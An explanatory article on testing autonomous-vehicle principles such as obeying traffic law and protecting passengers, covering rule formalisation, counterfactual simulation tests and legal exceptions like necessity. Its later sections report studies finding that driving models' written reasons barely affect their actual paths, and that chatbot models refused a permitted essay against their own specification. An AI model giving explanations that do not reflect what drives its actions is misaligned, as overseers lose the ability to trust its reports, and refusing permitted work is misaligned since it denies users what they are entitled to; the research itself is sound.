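# Testing the design principles of autonomous vehicles: obeying the law, protecting the user, and the cases where they conflict

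## Why a driverless car's principles have to be tested

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself with no person at the wheel, on at least some roads and in some conditions. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Several companies now run such cars as taxis. Waymo, the largest operator in California, carries passengers around the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County with the driver's seat empty.

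A human driver uses experience and common sense to handle a difficult situation on the spot. The engineers of an automated driving system (ADS) have to make many of these decisions in advance, and they start from general principles such as "obey traffic law" or "protect the people on board". A principle that seems indisputable can still cause the car to hit someone, or to break a more important principle, in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Testing a principle means looking for such situations before the car encounters them in traffic.

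In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. A car can usually meet both demands, but competent drivers occasionally break a traffic rule for a good reason, and an engineer who programs the car for such a moment needs to know which demand takes priority. Legal compliance has recently become more pressing in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 police, who could previously cite only a licensed human, can issue a notice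 to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic law.

Engineers also can't simply look up what good driving is. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have worked on the question for over a century and produced many principles and models, but no common framing for them.

### How the car drives

An ADS senses, predicts, plans and acts many times a second. When a car approaches a person standing at the kerb, cameras and other sensors detect the person, and perception software works out where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction software estimates what they will do next (probably wait, but perhaps walk). The motion planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next several seconds. The controls carry out the first part of that plan by steering, braking or accelerating, and the cycle repeats with new measurements.

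Principles take effect mainly in the motion planner. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a study by engineers from Ford and Stanford University, describes planners that plan about ten seconds ahead and pick the best path by optimisation. Designers can include a criterion as a hard constraint, which no path may violate, or as a cost, which is added to a total that the planner minimises. If a solid line is a hard constraint, the planner rejects every path across it, however bad the remaining paths are. If it is a cost, the planner will cross the line whenever doing so lowers the total, which might include crossing for a smoother ride.

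Every driverless system is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for. The British standards body's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023) lists weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. The ODD also determines which laws the car has to obey. Each American state writes its own traffic code, so a manoeuvre can be lawful in one ODD and forbidden in another.

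When the car cannot or should not continue, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has usually stopped. The name somewhat overstates how safe this is, since a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a proposed amendment to the UN text that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a more modest description.

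Some systems can also ask for remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer the vehicle's questions or suggest an action without steering it. D'Amato and colleagues allow for this where the law calls for judgement, because a person can interpret the situation and recommend a manoeuvre. But remote assistance takes time. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) reports that during a December blackout in San Francisco, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights while they waited for confirmation from remote staff. If someone steps off the kerb just ahead, no remote worker will answer in time, so the car will do whatever the engineers settled in advance.

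That last situation is an edge case, meaning a situation that is rare or near the limit of a rule, where the rule may give a bad or contradictory answer. Edge cases don't have to be dramatic. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), a car that followed every regulation might refuse to drive itself with a broken headlight at midday, when nobody needs the headlight.

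In an agenda published by Cal Poly, a Californian university, the organisers of a September 2015 workshop at Stanford asked whether such hard cases deserve the effort. D'Amato and colleagues expect them to be extremely rare, but still want developers to set the priorities beforehand so that the vehicles behave consistently. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who co-wrote that paper, observes in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car facing an unavoidable collision will do something, whether or not anyone designed that behaviour. If its makers decline to consider the case, the outcome will depend on their other rules.

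### Principle, rule and requirement

A principle is a general statement of what the vehicle should put first. A rule states a principle, or part of one, precisely enough for a computer to check it against a recorded or simulated drive. An engineering requirement states what some component of the car has to do. People often use these terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to say what a test has tested. Following distance, for example, exists in all three forms.

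One design principle for driverless cars is "obey traffic law". The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model text from which American states adapt their own codes, forbids drivers from following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Unlike a person, a computer cannot apply this rule, because the phrase contains no quantity to measure.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for driving software, turns the idea of a safe following distance into a rule that the distance to every vehicle ahead must stay above a stated threshold for the whole drive. A program can then check the record of a drive and report whether the car kept the rule and, if not, by how much it fell short. If the threshold is 20 metres and the car came within 14 metres of a vehicle ahead, it fell short by 6 metres.

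The requirement then goes to whoever builds the motion planner. In D'Amato and colleagues' version, the planner must not intentionally choose a path that brings the car within a minimum distance of another road user during the seconds it plans ahead, as long as other road users behave reasonably. The minimum distance may be larger at higher speeds, on slippery surfaces, in bad weather, or when the other road user is a pedestrian.

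Something can go wrong at each step. A following distance of twenty metres is generous in a traffic jam, but on a wet motorway a car covers it in less than a second. A car could keep to that distance perfectly on the motorway and still follow more closely than any court would think prudent, and the fault would then lie with the number rather than the law. D'Amato and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how hard this translation is. In their abstract, they present the development of lawful and ethical cars as "simply a matter of translating" principles into requirements, but in their introduction they call the step from legal precedent to algorithm "far from trivial", which the following-distance example supports.

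### The question at Ford

Ford has a company policy of always following the law. Gerdes recalls that his work with the company grew out of simple questions about whether that policy applies to automated driving and when, if ever, it is ethical for an automated vehicle to break traffic laws.

A company can give its staff that policy with little explanation because people can usually tell when an instruction no longer makes sense, but a planner given the same instruction as a hard constraint lacks that judgment. Carmakers do not agree on an alternative. Gerdes says some people in the industry favour "naturalistic driving", in which the automated car speeds if the humans around it are speeding. He sees no legal basis for this, and a company that has promised to follow the law would find it hard to adopt.

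D'Amato and colleagues work through the problem with an example that is useful beyond their own proposal. A driverless car is travelling on a road with one lane in each direction, separated by a double yellow line that it may not cross to overtake. A pedestrian steps out in front of the car, too close for it to stop in time. In one version the oncoming lane is empty, and in the other a car is approaching in that lane.

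Suppose the oncoming lane is empty and the engineers have programmed the car to obey the traffic code to the letter. The car brakes as hard as it can but stays on its own side of the road and hits the pedestrian. The legislators who drafted the rule about yellow lines are unlikely to have wanted this outcome.

Suppose the oncoming car is there again, and the vehicle's only principle is "protect the user", meaning the people on board. The vehicle would stay in its lane, because a head-on crash is about the worst thing that could happen to them. D'Amato and colleagues agree that it should stay in its lane, but their reason is what the car owes to the oncoming driver. Passenger safety alone also gives the vehicle a reason to brake more gently than it could. An emergency stop throws the passengers against their belts and risks a collision from behind, whereas hitting a pedestrian does comparatively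 little harm to people inside a car. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks more generally whether an automated vehicle should accept a small risk to itself and its passengers to spare other road users an equal or greater one. A vehicle designed only to protect its user would never accept that risk.

Similar situations occur on real roads. Chang and colleagues describe a scooter rider who fell from a bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved into the adjacent left lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. They compare this with a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. A loose exception to "obey the law", such as "the car may cross the line to avoid something in its way", would permit both manoeuvres.

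### The test as a loop

Because a repair can go wrong like this, one pass is rarely enough. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Isolate one principle. Find out what the car would do if this principle alone decided the matter, as in the two versions above. When several principles act together, one can hide a defect in another.
2. Make it checkable. Replace words such as "safe" or "reasonable" with conditions on things that a computer can measure: positions, speeds, distances, times.
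3. Look for scenarios that break it. Engineers vary the situation (an oncoming car or none, a wet road, a pedestrian who hesitates) until the car violates a rule, or keeps every rule and still does something plainly bad.
4. Judge the behaviour. A violation alone does not show that the car did wrong, since crossing the line on an empty road may be exactly what everyone wants. Someone has to compare the drive with a standard outside the rule, such as the wider law or the judgement of human drivers.
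5. Revise the principle, its wording or its rank among the others, and run the old scenarios again along with new ones.

*ScenicRules* covers much of this loop in a single project. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving objectives from earlier work, from not hitting pedestrians and cyclists down to keeping to the centre of the lane. They wrote each one as a rule with a measure of how badly a drive breaks it, and ranked the rules by priority. They then built simulated scenarios, some reconstructing near-accidents from real collision reports, and ran existing driving programs through them. They also report that their ranked rules align well with a public dataset of people's stated preferences among several drives. This comparison addresses a weakness they find in earlier efforts, which formalised traffic rules without checking that the result captured violations in real driving.

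### A bad principle or a missed pedestrian

If a test on the empty road ends with the car hitting the pedestrian, the fault may be in the principle or in its execution. The perception software may not have registered the pedestrian, so no principle about pedestrians was applied. The planner may have chosen a path over the line that the tyres could not hold. Or everything may have worked, and the system located the pedestrian, found the clear path and rejected it because it crossed a double yellow line. Only this last collision is evidence against "obey the law". The others are failures of execution, and rewriting the principle would not prevent them.

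Simulation makes the two kinds of failure easier to tell apart. Engineers can replay the scenario and give the planner the pedestrian's true position instead of the perception software's estimate. Scenic, the language Chang and colleagues use to write their test scenarios, supports testing perception, prediction or planning separately, as well as the complete system. If the collision no longer happens in the replay, perception was at fault. If it still happens, the engineers check whether the planner followed the rule. If it didn't, the planner has a defect. If it did and still hit the pedestrian, the rule is probably bad, and the engineers have to ask whether the principle was wrong or somebody translated it badly, as with the 20 metres on the motorway.

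Good outcomes need the same scrutiny as bad ones. A car that misses a pedestrian only because it lost track of the lane markings and drifted over the line has not passed a test of its principles. On public roads, it is sometimes easy to tell whether the principle or the software is at fault. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn, nobody proposed reconsidering the ban on the turn, and the police notified the company so that it could correct the software.

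Principle and execution cannot be fully separated, because a principle also has to suit the machine that will carry it out. D'Amato and colleagues allow for this in one respect. If the sensors fail after the car has predicted a collision, the planner should assume that the hazard is still there. They also argue on these grounds against a rival principle, that the car should minimise total harm in a crash. To follow it, the system would have to predict injuries several seconds ahead and distinguish between individual people in fine detail, and they wrote in 2022 that no system could do either. A car designed to follow that principle would repeatedly fail to carry it out, and ordinary engineering improvements would not fix the problem. This gives a designer a reason to reject the principle, whatever its philosophical merits.

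## Finding out which principles a system follows

Engineers can test a principle only if they know that the car follows it and what it requires. To find out, they can read the traffic codes, court decisions, company policies and ethics guidelines behind the system, or watch how the car behaves in situations where its priorities affect what it does. Engineers can learn a lot from reading when the designers wrote the rules into the motion planner themselves. If the planner learned to drive from examples, it may contain no written rules, and engineers have to infer its principles from its behavior.

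### What "obey the law" contains

Ford's policy of always following the law is simple to state, but it covers many rules. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and coded the relevant ones so that a car's software could look up which apply at any given time. They labelled each action "must" or "should", because only the "must" rules have legal backing. A developer who promises to obey the law therefore has to decide whether that includes the Code's recommendations. Following the rules to the letter can also look odd and worry people nearby, for example if a car turns off its headlights at night on a lit street, as Rule 113 allows.

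Some rules are explicit enough for a computer to check directly. The 2000 edition of the Uniform Vehicle Code, reproduced in NCUTCD's *2000 UVC Definitions and Chapter 11 (Rules of the Road)* (2021), requires drivers to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn. Drivers who overtake in the oncoming lane must leave it before they come within 200 feet of an approaching vehicle. Speed limits are just as explicit. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) explains that speeding may be an offence of strict liability, so a prosecutor has to prove only how fast the car was going, not what the driver intended. But a car that keeps to the limit can still break the law, since driving at the limit in bad weather may amount to driving without due care.

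Other rules need judgement. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to stay "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane". New York has enacted the same wording (New York State Senate, *Driving on roadways laned for traffic*). Oregon's courts have had to interpret it, and OregonLaws' *Failure to drive within lane* summarises their decisions. In *State v. McBroom* (2002), the court held that the centre line is not part of the lane, which a programmer can turn into a measurement. In *State v. Rosling*, the court held that drivers need some valid reason to leave the lane, but the programmer still has to work out which reasons are valid.

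In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken found similar wording in Dutch law, which requires drivers to keep right "as much as possible". He takes this to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic at the time, rather than as far as the car physically fits. He considers such vague terms less of a problem in traffic law than elsewhere, because drivers need precise rules to coordinate with one another. He also suggests that a developer can adopt a definite policy that complies with a vague term without settling the term's full meaning.

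A cautious policy can still break the law. Google once capped its cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and Prakken recounts that police in California stopped one doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. California forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic.

Many rules also have built-in exceptions. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep to the right half of the road, except when an obstruction forces them to cross the centre. Drivers who cross must give way to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. The same exception applies in no-passing zones, where the road markings otherwise forbid driving on the left.

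If the pedestrian who steps out on the road with the double yellow line counts as an obstruction, the code permits the car to cross the line when the oncoming lane is empty and requires it to give way when another car is close. D'Amato and colleagues reach the same answer in both versions of the example. A planner with the rule "never cross a double yellow line" would then be following an incomplete version of the law, and the collision on the empty road would result from the missing exception. Where no exception fits, a driver may still have the necessity defence, which excuses breaking a law when that was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater, imminent harm.

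Exceptions can also come from a ranking of rules. In Dutch law, traffic signs outrank general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions outrank both signs and rules. Collenette and colleagues found a similar order implicit in the UK Highway Code. The Dutch Road Traffic Act also contains a general ban on endangering or impeding traffic. According to Prakken, this ban covers dangerous driving that no detailed rule forbids, and overrides a detailed rule when following it would be dangerous. The legislation still left some conflicts open, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court had to settle one by ruling that drivers who are reversing, turning or changing lanes give way to all other traffic, whatever the other priority rules require.

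Because some legal rules outrank others, engineers often can't judge a car against one rule at a time. Dutch drivers must keep to the right-hand lane, except in a motorway traffic jam or when an officer directs them elsewhere. An engineer who sees the car in the left lane must check whether either exception applied before deciding whether it broke the rule. Prakken recommends that software convert the ranked rules into a version in which each rule lists its own exceptions, so that engineers can link the car's behaviour to that version.

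Some principles appear only in court decisions. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning circumstances for which the driver bears no blame. Courts rarely accept this defence. Prakken concludes from their decisions that drivers have to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court remarked, for example, that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam. In another case, which bears on "protect the user", a driver swerved at night to avoid a deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court did not expect the driver to accept a real risk of serious injury instead of swerving.

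Ethics guidelines are another source, though usually a less specific one. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended careful consideration of when automated vehicles might break traffic rules. Taking up that recommendation, Reed and colleagues propose that governments, with input from citizens, define "ethical goal functions" that developers would use to optimise how their cars drive. Anyone could then look up the priorities a car is meant to have.

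Someone who had read all these sources still wouldn't know which principle a particular car puts first. Prakken calls the behaviour of autonomous systems "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", because the law competes with social convention, common sense and the purpose of the trip. One of his examples is passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is illegal but nothing is coming. Two companies that both promise to obey the law could build cars that behave differently in that situation.

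### Planners that learn from examples

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the output resembles the examples. When a network plans the car's path, an engineer can't look inside it for the instruction about solid lines. Google was already moving in this direction in March 2016. In a passage that Prakken quotes, it reported that it gave its car general capabilities and "lots of practice" instead of teaching it to handle very specific things.

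Reed and colleagues doubt that a car can acquire principles in this way. Collisions are rare, so even a huge collection of drives contains few examples of the situations that matter most. A network that copies good decisions doesn't learn the reasons for them, which it would need in a new situation. It also can't justify its actions to a court after a crash. Prakken is less worried about this, since a log of the system's internal actions may be enough for a court. He still wants engineers to write the law out formally when the planner is learned, because they need something to check its driving against.

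### Changing one thing at a time

To infer a principle from behaviour, engineers can run the same simulated scene twice and change a single factor, keeping everything else the same, including positions, speeds, weather and the simulator's random numbers. If the car's path changes, the factor influenced it. A pedestrian on a two-lane road makes a good base scene.

Suppose engineers run the same test twice with the oncoming lane empty, changing only the line in the middle of the road. The car stays behind a double yellow line and hits a pedestrian, but it crosses a dashed line and misses them. The marking clearly made the difference, which is what would happen if the planner ranked "never cross a solid line" above "don't hit people". But this doesn't show that the network learned anything about the law. It may have learned only that cars rarely swing out on roads with solid lines, perhaps because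 those roads have more bends.

If the car crosses both the solid and the dashed line to avoid the pedestrian, it may rank the pedestrian above the marking, or it may ignore markings. Engineers can find out which by replacing the pedestrian with a slow lorry. A car that waits behind the lorry when the line is solid and overtakes when it is dashed responds to markings, so it probably crossed the solid line earlier because of the pedestrian. If the car crosses neither line for the pedestrian, engineers learn little, because it may never swerve in an emergency.

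Engineers can also run the scene with a passenger on board and then with the car empty. If the car brakes harder when empty, the planner is probably reducing the pedestrian's safety for the sake of the passenger's comfort or safety. The simulated weight has to stay the same in both runs, because an empty car is lighter and handles differently. Identical results don't prove that the planner gives the passenger no weight in its decisions. It may have no information about who is on board, and its designers may have made it drive as if someone always is.

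Replacing the pedestrian with a cardboard box of the same size, moving at the same speed, tests whether the car gives people special weight. If it crosses the line for the pedestrian but only brakes for the box, it treats them differently. If it crosses for both, it may be following a principle of avoiding every obstacle, or the perception software may have misclassified the box as a person. A 2014 report that Prakken quotes described Google's cars as detecting pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. A car like that might swerve for a tall box whatever its priorities were. Engineers can rule out misclassification by giving the planner the correct label and running the scene again.

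In all of these pairs, an unchanged path is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a factor can influence the planner without changing the path in a particular scene. If the pedestrian is far enough away for the car to stop, neither the line nor the passenger is likely to affect the path. Engineers should therefore repeat each pair at several distances, including some at which the car can only just stop. They also need a control, a change that should make no difference, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. If changing the coat shifts the path by 20 centimetres, an equal shift after changing the line is not evidence that the line affected the path.

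Even a clear pattern in a car's behavior usually fits more than one principle. Engineers should therefore write down the principle they have inferred, use it to predict what the car will do in scenes they haven't run yet, and then run those scenes.

### Models that state their reasons

Some driving models now write a reason before they produce a path, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so the car will slow down. These are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, generate text and plan a movement. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that this text is commonly said to make the models' decisions explainable. If that were true, engineers could learn a car's principles by reading its reasons.

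Manalu and colleagues tested the claim on four models. They kept the camera images fixed, rewrote the model's reason before it produced a path, and measured how far the new path departed from the original. In one example, "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" became a statement that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed. As a control, they reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the resulting shift. If reversing the reason moved the path by 50 centimetres and rewording it moved the path by 40, only the remaining 10 would count as an effect of the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

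Changing the meaning of the reason altered the path much less than blanking the cameras did, across different models and datasets. A safe car should sometimes ignore the reason, such as when the cameras plainly show a pedestrian and a researcher has replaced the reason with a false one. But the result also means that the text has little effect on the path, so a principle that appears in the text may not affect the driving.

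Manalu and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this difficulty by changing the scene instead of the text. They took the object that the model had given as its reason and erased it from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded edits that left a clue behind, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The model then wrote a reason and planned a path again, using the edited images. If the object caused the manoeuvre, both should change. The researchers conclude from both kinds of test that the models' reasons are only weakly coupled to their driving.

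Other work supports this finding. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment on Alpamayo-R1, one of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, in which small disturbances to the images changed the car's actions, sometimes causing a collision, while its stated reason stayed the same. A survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), suggests that this happens in some designs because the network produces the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. These designs work this way partly because long explanations take too much time for real-time driving. This can't be the whole explanation, since all four models in Manalu and colleagues' study compute the path from both the reasoning and the scene.

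Developers could try to train a model so that its stated reasons match its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), researchers rewarded a driving model for an accurate path and for reasoning that was faithful to its action. They trained it on American data and evaluated it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Their measure of faithfulness relied on another AI model, Gemini, so it is only as good as Gemini's judgement. Until there is better evidence, engineers should treat a stated reason as a guess and check it with a paired test. If the reason mentions a solid line, they can repeat the scene without the line and see whether the car drives differently.

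### Using disagreement to find gaps in written principles

A system's behaviour can also reveal problems in its written principles. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with the help of model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. Like traffic codes, these documents contain principles that can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated way to find these conflicts.

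The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real use, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one, a user who is about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with what is good for the business. The researchers also generated versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value, which made the choice harder. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had over 410,000 requests and selected a diverse set of 300,000.

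Zhang and colleagues then collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The researchers measured disagreement on a request by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

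Zhang and colleagues had reason to expect that disagreement between models would point to faults in the specifications. Training on a clear specification rewards the same behaviour every time, so models trained on it should behave alike. If the specification is ambiguous or doesn't cover a case, the training signal is inconsistent, and each model can settle on different priorities. The researchers checked this with five models that OpenAI trains to follow a single published specification, and used three language models to judge whether each answer complied. When the five answers differ widely, at least one should satisfy a clear specification, so if all five fail, the specification itself may be at fault.

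All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Across finer levels of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest to 9.7% at the highest. In individual cases, the researchers found real contradictions between principles. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and should also avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. In other cases, the specification wasn't detailed enough to distinguish very useful answers from much less useful ones, so every answer complied.

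Disagreement is a good way to choose which cases to read, but it doesn't prove that the specification is faulty. Even where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one answer passed about 95% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the judges, since the 9.7% figure comes from a majority vote and rises to 49.4% if any one judge's objection is enough. Agreement doesn't show that a specification is sound either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this breaks the specification's principle that no topic is off limits.

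Engineers could apply much of this method to traffic law. They would pair two principles, such as staying in lane and leaving room for cyclists, build scenes in which a car can't fully satisfy both, and run several planners bound by the same traffic code. Suppose a cyclist wobbles at the edge of a narrow lane. One planner moves partly over the lane marking to pass, and another slows down and stays behind. Either response could count as staying in lane "as nearly as practicable", so the disagreement shows engineers where the law needs an agreed interpretation. Scoring would be easier than for text, because a program can measure how far each car crossed the line and how close it came to the cyclist.

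Other parts of the method don't transfer as well. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of requests, but a driving scene has to be physically possible and a simulator has to run it. Cars also differ in their sensors and brakes, which can make them behave differently even when the rule is clear. Engineers can remove some of these differences by giving every planner the same simulated car and the true positions of everyone on the road. A harder problem is that a planner trained on recorded drives may never have learned from the traffic code, so its disagreements with other planners may reflect the drivers in its data. Comparing planners from different companies also requires access to them, but Collenette and colleagues note that developers are often unwilling to share even their code.

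Agreement between planners would be no more reassuring than agreement between chatbots was. Planners that learned from human drivers might all go slightly over the speed limit in fast-moving traffic, because those drivers did. A search for disagreement between planners would miss this, even though a speed limit is one of the easiest rules to check directly.

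## Where "obey the law" breaks down

It is easier to check whether a car obeys speed limits, lane markings, red lights and most other traffic rules than to decide whether it should always do so. Engineers can test "obey the law" by starting with cases where breaking a rule seems harmless and moving on to ones where more is at stake. In each case, they need to find out whether the law forbids the manoeuvre. Often it doesn't, because the rule has an exception, a court has interpreted it loosely, or a general defence applies. In other cases the manoeuvre is illegal but police tolerate it, which gives developers much less to rely on.

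### Crossing a line

A delivery van is double-parked on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid center line, and the oncoming lane is empty. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a German collection on automated driving, Gerdes and Thornton observe that city drivers will cross into the oncoming lane to pass such a vehicle rather than wait for its driver to return. An automated car whose planner treats the line as a hard constraint will stay behind the van until it moves.

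The Uniform Vehicle Code's exception for obstructions probably allows the car to go round, since nothing is coming. But the planner has to distinguish a van stopped for a delivery, which is probably an obstruction, from one waiting at a red light, which isn't, and the two can look alike from behind. Without the exception, the car would have to wait, because nobody is in danger and the only consequence would be a delay.

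The scooter case that Chang and colleagues describe is more urgent. The Waymo car could not both avoid the fallen rider and stay in position in its lane, so it swerved left. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the car was driving in Austin, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video*, so Texas law applies. The state's transport code requires drivers to stay "as nearly as practical entirely within a single lane" and to leave it only if they can do so safely.

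Texas judges have disagreed about whether a driver who fails to stay in a lane breaks the law if the movement is safe. In the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Leming v. State* (2016), an officer had followed a Jeep that drifted within its lane and touched the markings. He stopped the driver and later arrested him for driving while intoxicated. The court upheld the stop. Its leading opinion treated failing to stay in the lane as an offence even when nobody was at risk, as long as staying in the lane was practical.

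D'Amato and colleagues quote a more helpful passage from the same opinion, which allows drivers to deviate, when prudent, to avoid "an unexpected fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from his bike lane". They take this as express permission and would extend it to pedestrians and other fallen objects. The passage fits the scooter rider well, but it carries less authority than they suggest. *Leming* was a plurality opinion, meaning that no majority of the judges agreed on the reasoning. A lower appeals court noted that it is not binding, in an opinion published by Texas Courts.

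The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals settled the question six years later in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin* (2022). At about one in the morning, with no other vehicle nearby, a police officer stopped a rented U-Haul truck because its rear tyre had crossed a lane line for a few seconds. Six of the nine judges held that drivers break this law only if they leave the lane unsafely. Abbott (2024), in *Straightening out the FTMSL statute*, an article for Texas prosecutors, treats *Hardin* as having reversed the *Leming* plurality.

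So if the left lane was clear, the Waymo car did not break the Texas lane rule, and a planner with the rule "never leave the lane" would be stricter than the law. If another car had been alongside, the swerve would have been unsafe, and this reading of the law would not have made it legal.

The law may even require a swerve. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists "notwithstanding other provisions". They also cite California's civil jury instructions, under which ordinary care includes swerving when that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that braked but still hit a cyclist could therefore be at fault for staying in its lane.

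### Speeding up to avoid a crash

An absolute speed limit has no qualifier like "as nearly as practical", and D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code that justifies exceeding one. Suppose a driverless car is crossing a junction on a green light at the limit of 40 mph when another driver runs the red light. If neither car changes speed, the other car will hit the last metre of the driverless car's side in one second. If the driverless car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it will be 1.5 metres further forward by then, just enough to get clear, but it will be doing about 47 mph. If it brakes as hard as it can, at about 8 metres per second squared, it will be 4 metres further back, with its front end in the other car's path.

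The developer would have to rely on the necessity defence. It is an affirmative defence, which means that the defendant admits breaking the law and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. D'Amato and colleagues reproduce the six conditions that Florida's standard instructions give to criminal juries. Applied to the junction, they come out as follows:

1. *The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger, and did not intentionally cause it.* The other driver ran the red light, and the car's sensors recorded the approach.
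2. *The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.* A side impact could badly injure the passengers.
3. *The harm was real, imminent and impending.* It was one second away.
4. *The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid the danger except by committing the offence.* Braking would still have led to a collision, and I assume here a junction with no room to swerve.
5. *The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.* The car sped up because of the other car. Had it already been doing 47 mph to make up time, it would fail this condition.
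6. *The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.* A brief burst of speed hurts nobody if the road beyond the junction is clear.

The defence would probably succeed, but only because the car had so little warning. If it had detected the other driver half a second earlier, full braking would have left it about 9 metres further back at the moment of impact, and the other car would have passed in front. The car would then have had a lawful way to avoid the collision, so it would have failed the fourth condition. A slow perception system can therefore create the emergency that its developer later uses as a defence. D'Amato and colleagues argue that this should affect who is liable, but not what the car does. Even if the car is to blame for the situation, it should avoid injuring people.

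The balance of harms also changes if someone is on the crossing beyond the junction, because accelerating puts that person at risk. D'Amato and colleagues add that a court may regard the manoeuvre as negligent instead of necessary when the car can't tell what harm it might cause, for example because it is moving into an area its sensors can't see. They base their own exception to traffic law on these conditions.

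### Faster traffic and a passenger in distress

If the limit is 65 mph and everyone else is doing 72, necessity doesn't justify speeding, because no collision is imminent and the car can lawfully stay in the slow lane at 65. A developer who wants the car to keep up with traffic can point only to lenient policing. *My Car Broke the Law*, a post on the Michigan Technology Law Review blog, cites a British police guideline of "10% + 2", which would tolerate 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, but a car doing 34 there is still breaking the limit. The post also warns that if a car exceeded the limit by 1 mph to merge into the only safe gap, courts would probably find its manufacturer negligent per se, treating the offence itself as proof of carelessness.

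A passenger who needs a hospital has a much better reason to hurry. D'Amato and colleagues support the necessity defence with a line from *People v. Morris*, in which a judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code", although Morris lost the case.

One evening in May 1985, Ronald Morris rode his motorcycle through Ventura, California, ran a red light and a stop sign, and overtook in a bicycle lane. A police officer chasing him at about 70 mph could not catch up. Morris later argued that he had believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage, but he had not told the officer this. The California Superior Court Appellate Department (1987) upheld his conviction for reckless driving. He could have telephoned for help, and the person who needed it was not in his vehicle. Although the trial judge had let the jury consider a necessity defense, the appeal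 judges held that Morris was not entitled to one.

The remark about bleeding to death concerned a different case, where the driver, or presumably a passenger, has the medical emergency. The judges thought such a driver should at least have the chance to argue necessity. A robotaxi passenger having a heart attack would fit this description better than Morris did, but the developer would still have to show there was no reasonable alternative. The passenger or the remote staff can call an ambulance, whose crew can lawfully pass red lights. That option will often defeat the defence in a city, but it might not on a country road an hour from the nearest ambulance.

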